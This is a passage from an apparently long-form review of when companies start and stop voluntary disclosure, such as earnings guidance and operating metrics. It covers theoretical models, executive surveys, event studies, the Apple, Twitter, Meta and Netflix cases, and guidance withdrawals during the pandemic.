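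As in the one-period model with a disclosure cost, the manager would be better off if he could promise never to publish, but he can't resist publishing good news when the price is low. If each disclosure costs c, and δ is today's value of one dollar paid at the next disclosure, the whole series costs him cδ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.8, the series costs four times as much as a single disclosure.

How often the manager must publish depends partly on what investors expect, because any of a range of schedules can last once investors expect it. The manager prefers the least frequent one. Marinovic and Varas suggest that a company can steer investors towards that schedule by announcing a policy, even a non-binding one, and give as an example Coca-Cola's 2002 announcement that it would end quarterly earnings guidance. If they are right, a company that stops publishing a figure has good reason to announce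 the decision, because investors punish silence only when they were expecting a figure.

The threat of lawsuits can make a manager's silence good news to investors. Suppose that a deterioration is permanent, that outsiders discover a hidden one at a rate of 0.25 a year, and that the manager's penalty on discovery is equivalent to two years' pay at a healthy company. His pay tracks the share price. While the price is above 50, hiding bad news earns him more than the expected penalty. At 50 the two are equal, and he begins to admit bad news some of the time. He can't admit it every time, because investors would then take silence as proof of health and the price would jump, which would tempt him to hide bad news again.

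If companies deteriorate at a rate of 0.2 a year, a manager with bad news admits it at a rate of 0.15 a year once the price reaches 50. The price of a silent company then stops falling, because continued silence reassures investors just enough to offset the risk of a new deterioration. With a penalty of three years' pay, the price stops falling at 75. If publishing good news is expensive enough, healthy companies never do it and save the cost. Marinovic and Varas show that managers can therefore be better off under a severe threat of lawsuits than under none. When companies can recover, managers delay bad news longer, hoping never to have to publish it.

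This implies that a strong threat of lawsuits should make companies publish less good news and make it safer for them to stop. The evidence goes against the first part. Naughton and colleagues (2019), whose work Billings and colleagues (2021) discuss in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, found that companies published less good news and less bad news after the risk of litigation fell. The drop in bad news fits the model, but good news should have become more common, because silence no longer reassured investors. Billings and colleagues also point out that shareholders sue companies whether or not they give guidance, so never starting does not protect a company from a lawsuit over late bad news.

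The details of the law also affect disclosure. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) models how a court estimates what the share price would have been without an omission, and includes conditions under which managers have an incentive to withhold price-sensitive news. A later paper by Beyer and Dye, which Kinni (2023) described for Stanford's business school, considers a legal duty to update past disclosures. In their model, the duty doesn't change what managers disclose at first, and they disclose more over time, even though making the implicit commitment formal might be expected to put them off starting.

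### How the models compare

A first disclosure makes later silence more damaging when it convinces investors that the manager will have the next number too. This is true of most recurring operating figures. Einhorn and Ziv's model and Marinovic and Varas's model without lawsuits fit these figures best. The exceptions mostly involve isolated facts, managers who may have nothing to report, or a strong threat of lawsuits.

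| Model | Starting | Continuing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einhorn and Ziv | Unattractive, because later silence will cost more | Likely, because silence now looks like concealment | Most costly in the first silent period |
| Beyer and Dye | A poor number earns a reputation; a good one does not | Some managers publish bad news to protect their reputation | Cheap for a trusted manager who might have no number |
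| Guttman and colleagues | Worth delaying, because later news gets a better reading | Investors grow suspicious if a second fact does not follow | Not modelled |
| Aghamolla and An | Attractive even if it lowers today's price | Less likely after a disclosure | Cheaper after a disclosure |
| Kolb and Zhou | Immediate for dated good news, delayed for dated bad news | Nothing more to publish | No penalty |
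| Marinovic and Varas, no lawsuits | Worth the cost only once the price has fallen far enough | At regular intervals | A sharp fall if investors expected a figure |
| Marinovic and Varas, strong threat of lawsuits | Little reason to publish good news | Mostly bad news | Silence supports the price |

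## What executives say about starting and stopping

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, at 401 American companies in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. They listed six possible reasons for limiting voluntary disclosure and asked the executives how far they agreed with each.

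### Precedent as a stated motive

The most common reason public company executives gave for limiting disclosure was to avoid setting a precedent that would be difficult to continue, with 69.6 percent agreeing and 14.7 percent disagreeing. Another 58.8 percent agreed that they wanted to protect company secrets, and 46.4 percent wanted to avoid lawsuits if results fell short of their forecasts. Only 20.3 percent wanted to avoid regulators' scrutiny, although Graham and colleagues suspect that managers might not answer that question truthfully.

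Several of the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed would not forecast earnings, or start publishing non-financial indicators, because they might later want to stop. One compared starting to "getting on a treadmill" that you can't get off, because investors would expect the figure every quarter, whether the news was good or bad. This is close to the implicit commitment in Einhorn and Ziv's model, which appeared three years after the survey results. Graham and colleagues worried that executives might repeat what they had learned in business school. That seems less likely for this answer, because researchers had paid little attention to disclosure precedents at the time.

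The wording of the question leaves some doubt about what the executives feared. A precedent might be difficult to continue because investors would punish the firm for stopping, as the theory assumes, or because producing the figure every quarter takes a lot of work. The treadmill comparison suggests the first reason, but it came from one interview.

Insider ownership was the only company characteristic that made a statistically significant difference. Where insiders owned a large share of the company, 74.8 percent of executives agreed, compared with 61.8 percent where they owned little. Einhorn and Ziv expect the most reluctance from managers who will stay a long time and dislike risk, and managers with much of their wealth in the company plausibly fit both. Graham and colleagues suggest that insiders may instead want to keep their information advantage, including the freedom to delay bad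 news after selling shares.

Other comparisons in the survey give the model little support. The model implies that successful companies with a long history of silence should be the most reluctant to start disclosing. But agreement was higher at unprofitable companies (75 percent) than at profitable ones (68 percent), and almost the same at companies that gave little guidance (70.8 percent) as at those that gave a lot (68.4 percent). Even at private companies, which have no traded share price to protect, 66.7 percent agreed, though the sample included only 46 of them. Many executives may avoid precedents as a general rule, without working out how investors would react in their own case.

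In this survey, concern about secrets was more common among executives at companies that gave little guidance (66.4 percent) than at those that gave a lot (55.1 percent), a statistically significant difference. Concern about precedent did not help to predict which companies gave guidance, possibly because executives who already published a forecast were thinking of the next measure that investors might ask for.

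The survey is good evidence that executives consciously think about precedent, but it can't show how often precedent decides the matter. Executives could agree with any number of the six reasons, and on average they agreed with about two and a half. Since 69.6 percent cited precedent and 58.8 percent cited secrets, at least 28 percent must have cited both. A company that would hide its customer numbers from rivals anyway isn't staying silent because of precedent, even if its finance chief sincerely agrees with both reasons. The fear of precedent also didn't prevent most companies from setting one, because about four in five gave at least a little earnings guidance. The executives also saw large benefits in disclosure, and 92.1 percent agreed that it promotes a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting.

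Only 10.4 percent of the executives responded. If half of the others would have agreed about precedent, the share agreeing among everyone approached would be about 52 percent instead of 70. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between early and late responses, which is mildly reassuring because late respondents may resemble people who never respond. Their sample also contained few start-ups or companies in distress.

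### The same question in China

In *Financial Reporting and Disclosure Practices in China*, Lu, Shin and Zhang (2019) put a translated version of the question to the board secretaries of Chinese listed companies, who are the senior managers responsible for disclosure. The survey received 207 valid responses in 2017, a response rate of 9.9 percent.

| Reason for limiting disclosure | US, agree | US, disagree | China, agree | China, disagree |
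|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a precedent that may be difficult to continue | 69.6% | 14.7% | 40.1% | 14.0% |
| Protect company secrets or competitive position | 58.8% | 24.8% | 67.6% | 7.2% |
| Avoid lawsuits if results don't match forecasts | 46.4% | 25.5% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Avoid scrutiny by regulators | 20.3% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 30.9% |
| Avoid scrutiny by stockholders and bondholders | 16.8% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

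Concern about setting a precedent came second in China, well behind concern about revealing secrets. Few Chinese respondents rejected it, however, and the lower level of agreement reflects the 45.9 percent who were neutral. Excluding neutral responses, 74 percent agreed in China and 83 percent in the United States. The worry therefore extends beyond American companies and beyond 2003.

Lu and colleagues suggest that precedent matters less in China because companies there depend less on the stock market for funding and oversight. This explanation would fit the theory, but their data don't clearly support it. State-owned companies presumably need investors least, yet 48 percent of them cited precedent, compared with 37 percent of other companies, though the difference was not statistically significant.

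The concern about secrets is stronger because Chinese law gives intellectual property only limited protection. The founder of Leyard, which makes audio and video products, told Lu and colleagues that competitors could copy a new product within a few months of a detailed disclosure. According to the Rotman School of Management, a second survey of board secretaries, with 595 responses, supported the study's findings.

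### Companies that give guidance and companies that do not

A company that has never published a forecast must decide whether to take on a commitment, while one that publishes every quarter must decide whether to break one. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023) questioned the two groups separately in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*. In June 2021 they surveyed managers, mostly investor relations officers, at companies listed in the United States, and 357 (9.8 percent) responded. Of these, 59 worked at companies that gave no guidance. The survey defined guidance broadly, to include forecasts of sales or capital spending, and fewer than half of the companies that gave guidance forecast earnings per share.

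Managers rated each possible drawback of guidance from 0 to 6. The table gives the share who chose 5 or 6, whom Call and colleagues describe as "very much" concerned.

| Possible drawback of guidance | Companies that guide | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Investors focus too heavily on short-term results | 41% | 64% |
| Results fall short of guidance | 41% | 59% |
| Shareholder lawsuits become more likely | 9% | 47% |
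| Managers put short-term targets ahead of long-run value | 9% | 36% |
| Answering investors' questions takes substantial resources | 6% | 32% |
| Competitors learn proprietary information | 13% | 24% |

The gap on lawsuits is far too large to be a sampling accident, even though the 47 percent comes from only 59 respondents and has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. Non-guiding companies may face a greater risk of lawsuits, or they may overestimate the risk because they have never given guidance. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Even among guiding companies with a high litigation risk by a standard measure, only 11 percent of managers were very concerned about lawsuits.

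The managers may also have been justifying what their companies already do. Those at non-guiding companies rated all nine drawbacks in the survey as more serious, and all ten possible benefits as smaller, than managers at guiding companies did. Managers defending their company's policy would answer this way, but so would managers whose companies avoided guidance because they had more to lose from it. The two groups also differed in industry and job title. Just over half of the non-guiding respondents worked in financial services, and half were chief financial officers, compared with less than a quarter of the whole sample.

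Many companies that don't issue guidance may stay silent simply because they see little to gain from it, whether or not they fear setting a precedent. Only 25 percent of managers at non-guiding companies strongly expected guidance to help them manage analysts' expectations, compared with 79 percent at guiding companies. The figures for reducing share price volatility were 7 percent and 38 percent.

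Precedent was not among the nine drawbacks, so we can't tell from the survey whether executives worry about it less than they did in 2003. The concern about investors' questions is fairly similar, since it involves a burden that continues after the first forecast. One manager said that guidance "controls almost every conversation you have" because anything inconsistent with the published forecast could be a problem. Call and colleagues also asked guiding companies whether the common practice of publishing guidance with quarterly results leads investors to expect guidance every time. About 60 percent strongly believed that it does, and 11 percent did not believe it at all.

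The low figures for secrets aren't directly comparable with the earlier survey, in which 58.8 percent of executives wanted to protect them. Graham and colleagues asked about all voluntary financial disclosure and counted anyone who agreed, while Call and colleagues asked about guidance and counted only strong concern. Guidance usually covers the whole company, so competitors learn little from it about any one product. Protecting secrets could still be a strong reason not to disclose more detailed operating numbers.

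This survey also includes few companies that don't give guidance. While 83.5 percent of respondents said their companies gave guidance, a standard database recorded it for only 30 percent of American public companies in 2019. This is partly because the database misses certain kinds of guidance, but companies that give guidance were also more likely to respond. Call and colleagues don't separate companies that never started giving guidance from those that started and then stopped, although the two groups could have quite different views of how hard it is to stop.

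### What would make a company stop

Sarah Williamson, chief executive of FCLTGlobal, compares quarterly guidance to smoking. "It's a lot easier not to start than to quit," she says in Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*, which adds that many newly public companies never take up the practice. Williamson campaigns against quarterly guidance, but managers who provide guidance also describe it as hard to give up. Call and colleagues asked them about nine possible reasons to suspend or end it. For eight of the nine, more managers said the reason would not affect them at all than said it would very much lead them to stop.

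The exception was a more uncertain business environment, which 60 percent said would very much lead them to suspend or end guidance. This fits the models based on investors' doubt, in which investors are least suspicious of silence at such times. Nineteen percent said other companies in their industry stopping would very much lead them to do so, which would make their own silence less conspicuous. Only 6 percent said this about the harm from revealing proprietary information, so companies rarely seem to stop giving guidance to protect secrets.

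The pandemic gave these managers an unusually good excuse to stop issuing guidance. In the spring of 2020, 44 percent of companies that issued guidance withdrew existing forecasts, but most had returned to normal by June 2021. That month, 71 percent of managers reported no change in their company's guidance policy, 12 percent said they gave less guidance than before, 9 percent gave more, and 8 percent had suspended it temporarily. One manager recalled that the company considered stopping when many others did, but instead simplified its guidance and widened the range slightly.

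No manager said that their company had permanently stopped giving guidance, but the survey's design almost guaranteed this result. Call and colleagues first asked whether a company normally gives guidance, and put the pandemic questions only to managers who said yes. A manager whose company had quit for good in 2020 would probably have said no and received the questions for non-guiding companies, which did not cover the pandemic. This result therefore can't show that companies felt unable to stop.

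Managers also have reason to present their decisions favourably, especially decisions to stop. Only 4 percent said expecting poor results would very much lead them to stop giving guidance, and 70 percent said it would not at all. Few managers would want to admit to hiding bad news, especially when the researchers could link their answers to their companies, and some may sincerely believe they would keep giving guidance. Yet a 2008 study by Jennifer Wu Tucker and two coauthors, described by Kiplinger, found that most companies that stopped quarterly guidance in the early 2000s did so because they were performing poorly.

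## What happened to companies that stopped: averages and cases

Researchers can use company records to check what managers say about stopping. To see how investors react, they use an event study, which compares a share's return in the few days around an announcement with the return predicted from market movements. The difference is the abnormal return, and averaging it over many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news on individual shares.

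### How share prices reacted to announcements

Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, studied American companies that publicly gave up quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect at the start of that period, barred companies from giving forecasts only to favoured analysts, so a company that renounced guidance could not continue it privately. Chen and colleagues searched press releases and conference calls and found only 96 such companies. Of these, 72 had ended quarterly guidance altogether and 24 had switched to annual forecasts.

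The headline result, an average three-day abnormal return of −4.8 percent, covers only the 19 companies that announced the change separately from their quarterly results. With so few companies, the figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points in either direction. The other 54 companies with usable data announced the change together with their results and lost an average of 2.7 percent. All 73 together lost an average of about 3.2 percent, and about a third of them did not fall.

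Shares fell further when analysts also cut their profit forecasts. Chen and colleagues measured how much analysts had changed their forecasts for the quarter after the announcement, compared with what they had forecast in the quarter before the announcement. When the cut equaled 1 percent of the share price, the abnormal return was about 2.7 percentage points lower. This suggests that investors took the decision to stop as a sign of trouble and were often right. But analysts may have cut some forecasts because the company had stopped helping them, or because of bad results published on the same day.

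For companies that announced they were stopping alongside their results, bad news about profits can explain the entire average loss. The estimates imply that such a company's shares would have gained about 1.6 percent if its results had matched expectations and analysts hadn't changed their forecasts. For companies that announced separately, the same calculation still gives a loss of 4.8 percent. Investors may have expected trouble beyond the next quarter, which these forecasts don't cover. They may also have seen the shares as riskier. Shares of companies that stopped became more sensitive to market movements, and the increase was larger than for companies that continued. But the companies with the largest increases did not lose more when they announced, so Chen and colleagues favour bad news as the main explanation.

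Companies that said they wanted investors to focus on the long term did about 5.7 points better than other companies that stopped, after adjusting for size, past performance and several other differences. Companies that had met analysts' forecasts in all of the previous eight quarters also did about 3 points better than those that had met them in six. This fits Beyer and Dye's idea that a trusted manager can stop without much harm, although a record of meeting forecasts may just indicate a healthier business.

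Companies with a longer history of guidance were less likely to stop. The median company that stopped had issued about 11 quarterly forecasts, compared with about 15 for those that continued. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, only the most recent disclosure matters, so a long series should give a company no more reason to continue than a short one. Either investors' expectations build up more gradually than the model assumes, or the companies best suited to guidance both issue more forecasts and are less likely to stop.

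### Why companies stopped

In *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, the 2008 study that Kiplinger describes, Houston, Lev and Tucker identified stoppers differently. They looked for companies that gave guidance in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then gave none for the next four, whether or not the companies announced the change. They found 222 stoppers between the start of 2002 and early 2005, and compared them with 676 companies that continued. They concluded, in both the draft and the final version published in 2010, that poor performance was the main cause of stopping.

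| Before the company stopped | Stoppers | Companies that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which profit met or beat analysts' forecasts | 69% | 83% |
| Quarters with a loss | 28% | 18% |
| Share return over a year, relative to the market | −24% | 0% |
| Recent or announced change of chief executive or finance chief | 20% | 9% |

These differences largely remain when Houston and colleagues analyze them together. Other things equal, the odds of stopping were about 2.4 times as high for a company that had met analysts' forecasts in two of the last four quarters as for one that had met them in all four. Losses and missed forecasts also became more common each quarter among the stoppers as their last forecast approached, but not among the other companies.

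This contradicts the managers in Call and colleagues' survey, who mostly denied that expecting poor results would lead them to stop. The managers' other answers fit the evidence better. Companies stopped more often when analysts disagreed about their profits, a sign that those profits were hard to predict, and when fewer companies in their industry gave guidance. Announcements also clustered in early 2003, just after Coca-Cola's, and at least 13 of the companies in Chen and colleagues' sample cited what others were doing to explain their decision. A small company that stopped alone would have looked as if it had something to hide, but after Coca-Cola stopped, it could claim to be following a trend.

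A change in top management multiplied the odds of stopping by about 2.6, after allowing for poor performance. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, a new chief executive inherits the precedent, whereas in Beyer and Dye's the reputation for candour belongs to the manager, so a newcomer has less to lose by stopping. The finding fits Beyer and Dye's model slightly better, though new managers also tend to change many policies at once.

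Outside shareholders can also lead a company to stop giving guidance. Activist hedge funds buy stakes in companies to press for changes. *Activist hedge funds and firm disclosure* (2015) reports that companies are more likely to stop giving guidance, or to make it less informative, in the quarter after such a fund invests. This happens even at companies that have had good quarters, so stopping is not always a sign of trouble.

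Many of the 222 companies that stopped quarterly guidance did not go completely silent. Only 31 also ended their annual guidance, and 68 had resumed quarterly guidance by October 2006, after a median gap of six quarters. Houston and colleagues found some evidence that the companies that resumed had fewer losses and better earnings during the gap than those that did not. Managers in the theoretical models behave similarly. If investors have seen other companies do this, they have reason to be suspicious when another one stops.

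The companies that stopped did not invest more afterwards, although critics of guidance would expect them to. Houston and colleagues found no increase in their combined spending on research and capital equipment over two years, relative to companies that continued. Among companies that did any research, research spending alone rose slightly, but the increase was no longer statistically significant under other methods. This is weak evidence about what a healthy company would do, because a company with falling profits may have little to invest whether or not it publishes forecasts.

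### Where the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found that analysts did not abandon companies that stopped, but Houston and colleagues found that some did. Houston and colleagues attribute the difference to the samples. All 96 of Chen's companies had announced their decision, compared with 26 of Houston's 222. In Houston's sample, companies that stopped without announcing it lost an average of 0.58 analysts relative to companies that continued. The 20 that announced close to the time they stopped lost 0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

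The contrast is weaker than it looks. With only 20 announcers, the true loss could be as large as a full analyst, so we can't conclude from the data that announcing protected them. In Chen and colleagues' own sample, the average number of analysts fell from 7.9 to 7.4, almost the same loss that Houston and colleagues estimate, although the median rose slightly. With 55 companies, a loss of half an analyst was hard to distinguish from chance. The same small effect may be present in both studies, but only the larger study had enough companies to detect it.

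The companies in Houston's sample that stopped mostly missed out on growth in analyst coverage rather than losing coverage. The average number of analysts covering them fell by only 0.07, while it rose by 0.70 for companies that continued. Analysts prefer to follow companies that are doing well, so some of those that stopped would probably have missed out even if they had continued.

The studies also disagree about whether companies made up for the missing forecasts with other information. Chen and colleagues counted the words in 86 companies' earnings press releases and found that the releases grew by an average of 8.5 percent, though the median increase was 2 percent. Houston and colleagues counted statements about the future, such as planned store openings or expected profit margins, in press releases, quarterly reports and conference calls. Of the 97 companies they examined, 46 made fewer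 such statements after stopping, 30 made more and 21 made the same number. Both findings can be true, because a company with disappointing results may write at length to explain the past quarter while avoiding the next one. The count of statements about the future is more relevant to investors who have lost a forecast.

In both studies, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and more scattered, but the changes were modest for most companies. In Chen's sample, the average forecast error rose from 43 to 73 percent of the forecast at companies that stopped and fell slightly at those that continued. But the median error rose by similar amounts, from 9 to 14 percent at companies that stopped and from 7 to 13 percent at the others, so a few companies with very large errors account for most of the difference in averages. Houston and colleagues estimate that the error rose by 0.03 percent of the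 share price, or about 1.5 cents on a $50 share. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because managers know things that analysts don't. A company's own guidance was more accurate than the latest analyst forecast in 70 percent of cases, according to a plain-language summary by Houston, Lev and Tucker.

### Announcers and quiet stoppers

The final version of *Is silence golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) included companies that stopped quietly as well as those that announced it. It again found a negative three-day return when companies announced they were stopping, less accurate and more scattered forecasts afterwards, and no change in share price volatility or the number of analysts. Leaving out the companies that stopped quietly therefore can't fully explain why the 2006 draft and Houston and colleagues disagreed about the number of analysts.

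The main change between the 2006 draft and the published version concerns long-term investors. The draft found no evidence that companies that stopped had more of them, and concluded that the talk of long-term thinking was mostly a cover for poor performance. In the published version, Chen and colleagues give two reasons why companies announce that they are stopping. Some do not expect to have good news to report. Others have long-term investors, who care less about the next quarter and so give managers less reason to forecast it.

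A company that quietly stops giving guidance can start again as soon as it has something good to report. Publicly renouncing guidance makes that harder, so a company will do it only if it expects little good news or has shareholders who would not care. If investors can't tell these two kinds of company apart, those with patient shareholders and good prospects lose value along with the troubled ones. This may be why share prices fell less for companies in the draft's sample that gave the long term as their reason, if investors found the explanation believable.

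Companies that announced they were stopping guidance also differed beforehand from those that stopped quietly. Houston and colleagues found that the announcers had better earnings, more predictable profits and more changes in top management, but worse share returns. They also tended to be in industries where guidance was common. This last finding fits Marinovic and Varas's model, because a company whose competitors all publish forecasts gains most from telling investors not to expect one.

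It is unclear whether announcing the stop hurts a company's share price less than stopping quietly. An event study measures the reaction around a known date, and a quiet stop doesn't have one. Investors may not realise for several quarters that a company has stopped, and results and other news also affect the share price during that time. The fall of 3 to 5 percent therefore applies only to companies that announced they were stopping.

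### Investors may overlook a missing forecast

The theory of disclosure assumes that investors notice when a company is silent and understand why. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* (Zhou and Zhou, 2020) tested this by looking at what happened when companies that had given no guidance for a quarter published their results. If investors had already allowed for the bad news that silence implies, the results should not have surprised them on average.

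Shares of companies that gave no guidance lost an average of 0.41 percent relative to companies of similar size, from two days before the results to five days after. Their relative return was 0.59 percentage points lower than in quarters when companies gave guidance. The silent companies also reported worse earnings, so their silence signaled bad news, and investors had not marked the shares down enough beforehand.

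Zhou and Zhou trace the mistake to two causes. First, investors have limited attention, and a missing forecast takes more thought to interpret than a published one. Second, investors who do understand may be unable to act, because to profit from a fall they must borrow shares and sell them, which can be expensive or impossible. They also found that companies give less guidance where these obstacles are greater, as one would expect if silence is safer there.

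The uniform example from earlier sections shows how this kind of mistake encourages silence. With a 0.8 chance that the manager has the number, fully rational investors pay 30.9 for a silent company. Suppose investors instead go only halfway from 50, the value they would assign if they ignored the silence, to the value the silence implies. The price of a silent company rises to 40.8, and informed managers withhold about 41 percent of their numbers instead of 31 percent. Silent companies are then worth only 31.6 on average, so their prices fall by about 9 points when the truth comes out.

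This is consistent with the claim that investors punish silence, but some of the penalty arrives late. The 0.41 percent measures only the bad news that investors missed, not what they had already taken into account, so it could be a small remainder of a large penalty or most of a small one. A chief executive who plans to sell shares before the next results can therefore benefit from staying silent, while the remaining shareholders lose money afterwards.

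The finding also suggests that the public announcements are a special case. Announcing the end of guidance in a press release attracts attention that simply omitting a forecast may not. But if a company is followed by dozens of analysts, someone will probably notice a missing figure, and the best-known cases of companies dropping an operating number all involve such companies.

### Companies that dropped an operating number

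Apple clearly knows how many iPhones it has sold. If withholding a number were safe only when investors doubted that the company had it, they should assume the worst when a company stops publishing an operating number. Four large technology companies have stopped publishing one.

| Company and date of announcement | Number dropped | Share price on the first trading day afterwards | Other news at the same time |
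|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, November 2018 | iPhones, iPads and Macs sold | −6.6% | Forecast holiday-quarter sales of $89–93 billion, when analysts expected about $93 billion |
| Twitter, February 2019 | Monthly users | −9.8% | A weak sales forecast, and costs expected to rise by about 20% |
| Meta, February 2024 | Daily and monthly users of Facebook | +20.3% | Sales up 25%, a first dividend and $50 billion of new share buybacks |
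| Netflix, April 2024 | Subscribers, and revenue per subscriber | −9.1% | Nearly twice as many new subscribers as analysts expected, but a sales forecast slightly below expectations |

Apple's finance chief, Luca Maestri, told analysts that unit sales over 90 days did not necessarily reflect the strength of the business. Tim Cook, the chief executive, compared them to the number of items in a shopping cart, which is a poor guide to the bill. The latest results supported this argument, with iPhone unit sales up less than 1 percent in a year and iPhone revenue up 29 percent because the average price was much higher. But Apple could not keep raising prices at that rate, and many investors suspected that it expected unit sales to fall.

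Investors were soon proved right about the business. In January 2019 Apple cut its forecast for the holiday quarter to about $84 billion, mainly because of weak demand in China, and the shares fell another 10 percent in a day. iPhone revenue that quarter was 15 percent lower than a year earlier. Shareholders sued over remarks Cook had made about China on the day of the original announcement, and Apple settled in 2024 for $490 million. The judge who allowed the case to proceed found it plausible, as investors had, that Apple stopped reporting unit sales because it expected them to decline.

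A year after the announcement, Apple's shares were 15 percent above their price on the day before the fall, a slightly larger gain than that of the American market as a whole. Apple had also begun to publish the profit margin on its services, which investors had long wanted and which may have partly made up for the information they had lost.

Netflix told shareholders that subscriber growth had been a good guide to its potential when it had little revenue or profit, but that revenue, profit margins and viewing time were now better measures. Advertising and a wider range of prices meant that one subscriber could be worth much more than another. Netflix gave almost a year's notice that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers, and the three quarterly counts it published in that time showed a total gain of 32 million. A company trying to hide an imminent decline would probably not have done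 this.

Subscriber growth slowed after the counts ended. Netflix had promised to announce major milestones, and in January 2026 it reported that it had passed 325 million subscribers. If the total was close to that figure at the end of 2025, Netflix added about 23 million subscribers that year, compared with 41 million in 2024. Revenue grew by about 16 percent in both years. The count had become a poorer guide to revenue, as Netflix had argued, but it was also about to look less flattering. Reporting only milestones helps a company in this position because it can choose the thresholds and never has to report a bad quarter for subscriber growth.

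It is hard to know how much of the 9.1 percent fall came from the decision to stop, because a fall of that size was not unusual. Netflix's shares had moved 3 to 16 percent in a day after each of its previous four quarterly results. When the company announced in October 2022 that it would stop forecasting subscriber numbers but still report them, the shares rose 13 percent the next day because it had just returned to growth. A year after the 2024 announcement, the shares were 59 percent higher than before it.

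Twitter replaced its monthly user count with a daily count of users who could see advertisements. The timing favored Twitter, since monthly users had fallen from 330 million to 321 million over the previous year while the daily count had grown by 9 percent to 126 million. When the daily count reached 134 million the next quarter, the shares rose by about 16 percent in a day, to above their price before Twitter announced the change. Investors seemed willing to accept the replacement. But only Twitter could calculate the new measure, and in 2022 the company admitted that it had overstated the count by up to 1.9 million users for three years.

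Meta replaced its counts of Facebook users with measures covering all of its apps together. Facebook was still growing, with 2.1 billion daily users, and investors had far more important news to consider that day. The 20 percent rise in Meta's share price therefore doesn't show that they welcomed the change, only that good news can easily outweigh the loss of a familiar number.

Investors did not assume the worst in any of these cases, although unravelling predicts that they would. One reason may be that large companies must publish their revenue by law, which limits how bad the missing number can be. A company that reports rising subscription revenue and has not raised its prices much cannot have lost half its subscribers. Investors would have to guess more about a figure that no mandatory report helps to check. Netflix's experience may have somewhat reassured other companies. Disney announced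 in August 2025 that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers for Disney+ and Hulu.

### Whether stopping reveals trouble or causes harm

A company's share price may fall when it stops a disclosure series because investors have learned about problems that would have come out anyway. In that case, stopping only changed when the price fell. Alternatively, the company may be worth less because it publishes less, for instance because investors demand a higher return for holding a share they understand less well.

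An event study alone can't separate the effect of stopping guidance from the effect of the bad news behind it, because nobody observes what would have happened if the company had continued. Suppose a company expects disappointing profits. If it publishes a poor forecast, its shares fall by 8 percent. If it stops giving guidance instead, they fall by 5 percent, and by another 3 percent when the results arrive. The event study records a 5 percent loss from stopping, but the decision has cost shareholders nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that finance chiefs regard missing their own forecast as worse than not giving one. Stopping may therefore do less damage to a company that expects to miss its forecast.

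Most of the evidence suggests that stopping reveals trouble. Companies stopped after bad results, and the shares fell furthest where analysts also cut their forecasts. Apple's sales fell in the next quarter. The harm from publishing less looks smaller and is harder to measure. The best evidence for it is the 4.8 percent loss at companies that announced the stop separately from their results. Short-term forecast cuts don't explain that loss, but the figure again comes from very few companies.

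Investors do lose some information when a company stops giving guidance. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel found in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research* that share prices then react more strongly to changes in analysts' recommendations, especially if the company was already hard to understand or had given detailed forecasts. Analysts' work becomes more valuable, which changes how investors learn about the company but need not make the company worth less.

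If publishing less did lasting harm, companies that give guidance should do better than those that don't. The consulting firm McKinsey found no evidence that guidance improves shareholder returns or makes share prices less volatile, according to Fox Business' *200 CEOs including Dimon, Buffett urge companies to make this change*. The only significant effect it found was that trading volume rose when companies began to give guidance. Companies choose whether to give guidance, which weakens this comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with a large permanent penalty for not giving it.

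The distinction matters less, however, to a manager deciding whether to start. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, the main drawback of setting a precedent is that investors' doubt no longer protects the manager. A chief executive who fears being unable to hide a bad quarter has as much reason to avoid starting as one who fears that silence will damage the company.

Measuring that cost would require comparing a company that stops with a similar company that never started and has equally bad news. Chen and colleagues and Houston and colleagues instead compared companies that stopped with companies that continued. They found that companies that stop tend to be in trouble and that investors react badly to the announcement, but they could not tell how much better the same companies would have done if they had never published a forecast.

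## The pandemic as a test of whether companies feel trapped

A company that wants to stop forecasting its earnings but fears how investors would react looks the same as one that is happy to continue, because both publish a forecast every quarter. Chen and colleagues studied companies that stopped despite the likely fall in their share price, so their sample doesn't show how many others keep forecasting to avoid that fall. To find those others, researchers need to see which companies stop during a period when stopping would do little harm to the share price.

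The spring of 2020 came close to this. COVID-19 made forecasts obsolete within weeks, and so many companies withdrew them that a withdrawal no longer marked a company as troubled. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021), 851 companies announced withdrawals between mid-March and the end of May. By late June, more than 40 percent of S&P 500 companies had pulled their guidance.

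### Withdrawing a forecast without a penalty

Companies used to withdraw forecasts rarely, and doing so was costly. Marshall and Skinner (2017), in *Guiding in the Face of an Obligation to Update*, looked at companies whose annual earnings forecast turned out to be wrong by more than 1 percent of the share price. Nearly all of them told investors before the year ended, usually by publishing a new forecast. Only about one in 20 withdrew the forecast without replacing it. Over the three days around the announcement, their shares returned 4 percentage points less than the shares of companies that published a new forecast, after adjusting for other differences.

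Hope, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is silence golden sometimes?*, tested whether investors reacted the same way in the pandemic. They compared 272 companies that withdrew guidance in March 2020 with companies that had given guidance before February and did not withdraw it through June. They measured each company's exposure to the pandemic by how often COVID-related words appeared in its conference calls. Companies with more exposure were more likely to withdraw guidance, as were those whose share prices had become more volatile. Poor future performance did not help predict which companies withdrew. Aaron (2021), in *Withdrawal of management earnings guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found that the companies most affected by the pandemic were the most likely to withdraw.

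Investors noticed the withdrawals, since trading volume rose sharply, but Hope and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices. After the withdrawals, analysts disagreed more about future profits but were no more pessimistic on average. Share prices were so erratic in March 2020 that the researchers could have missed a 1 percent fall, though a 4 percent fall would have been much harder to miss in a sample of this size.

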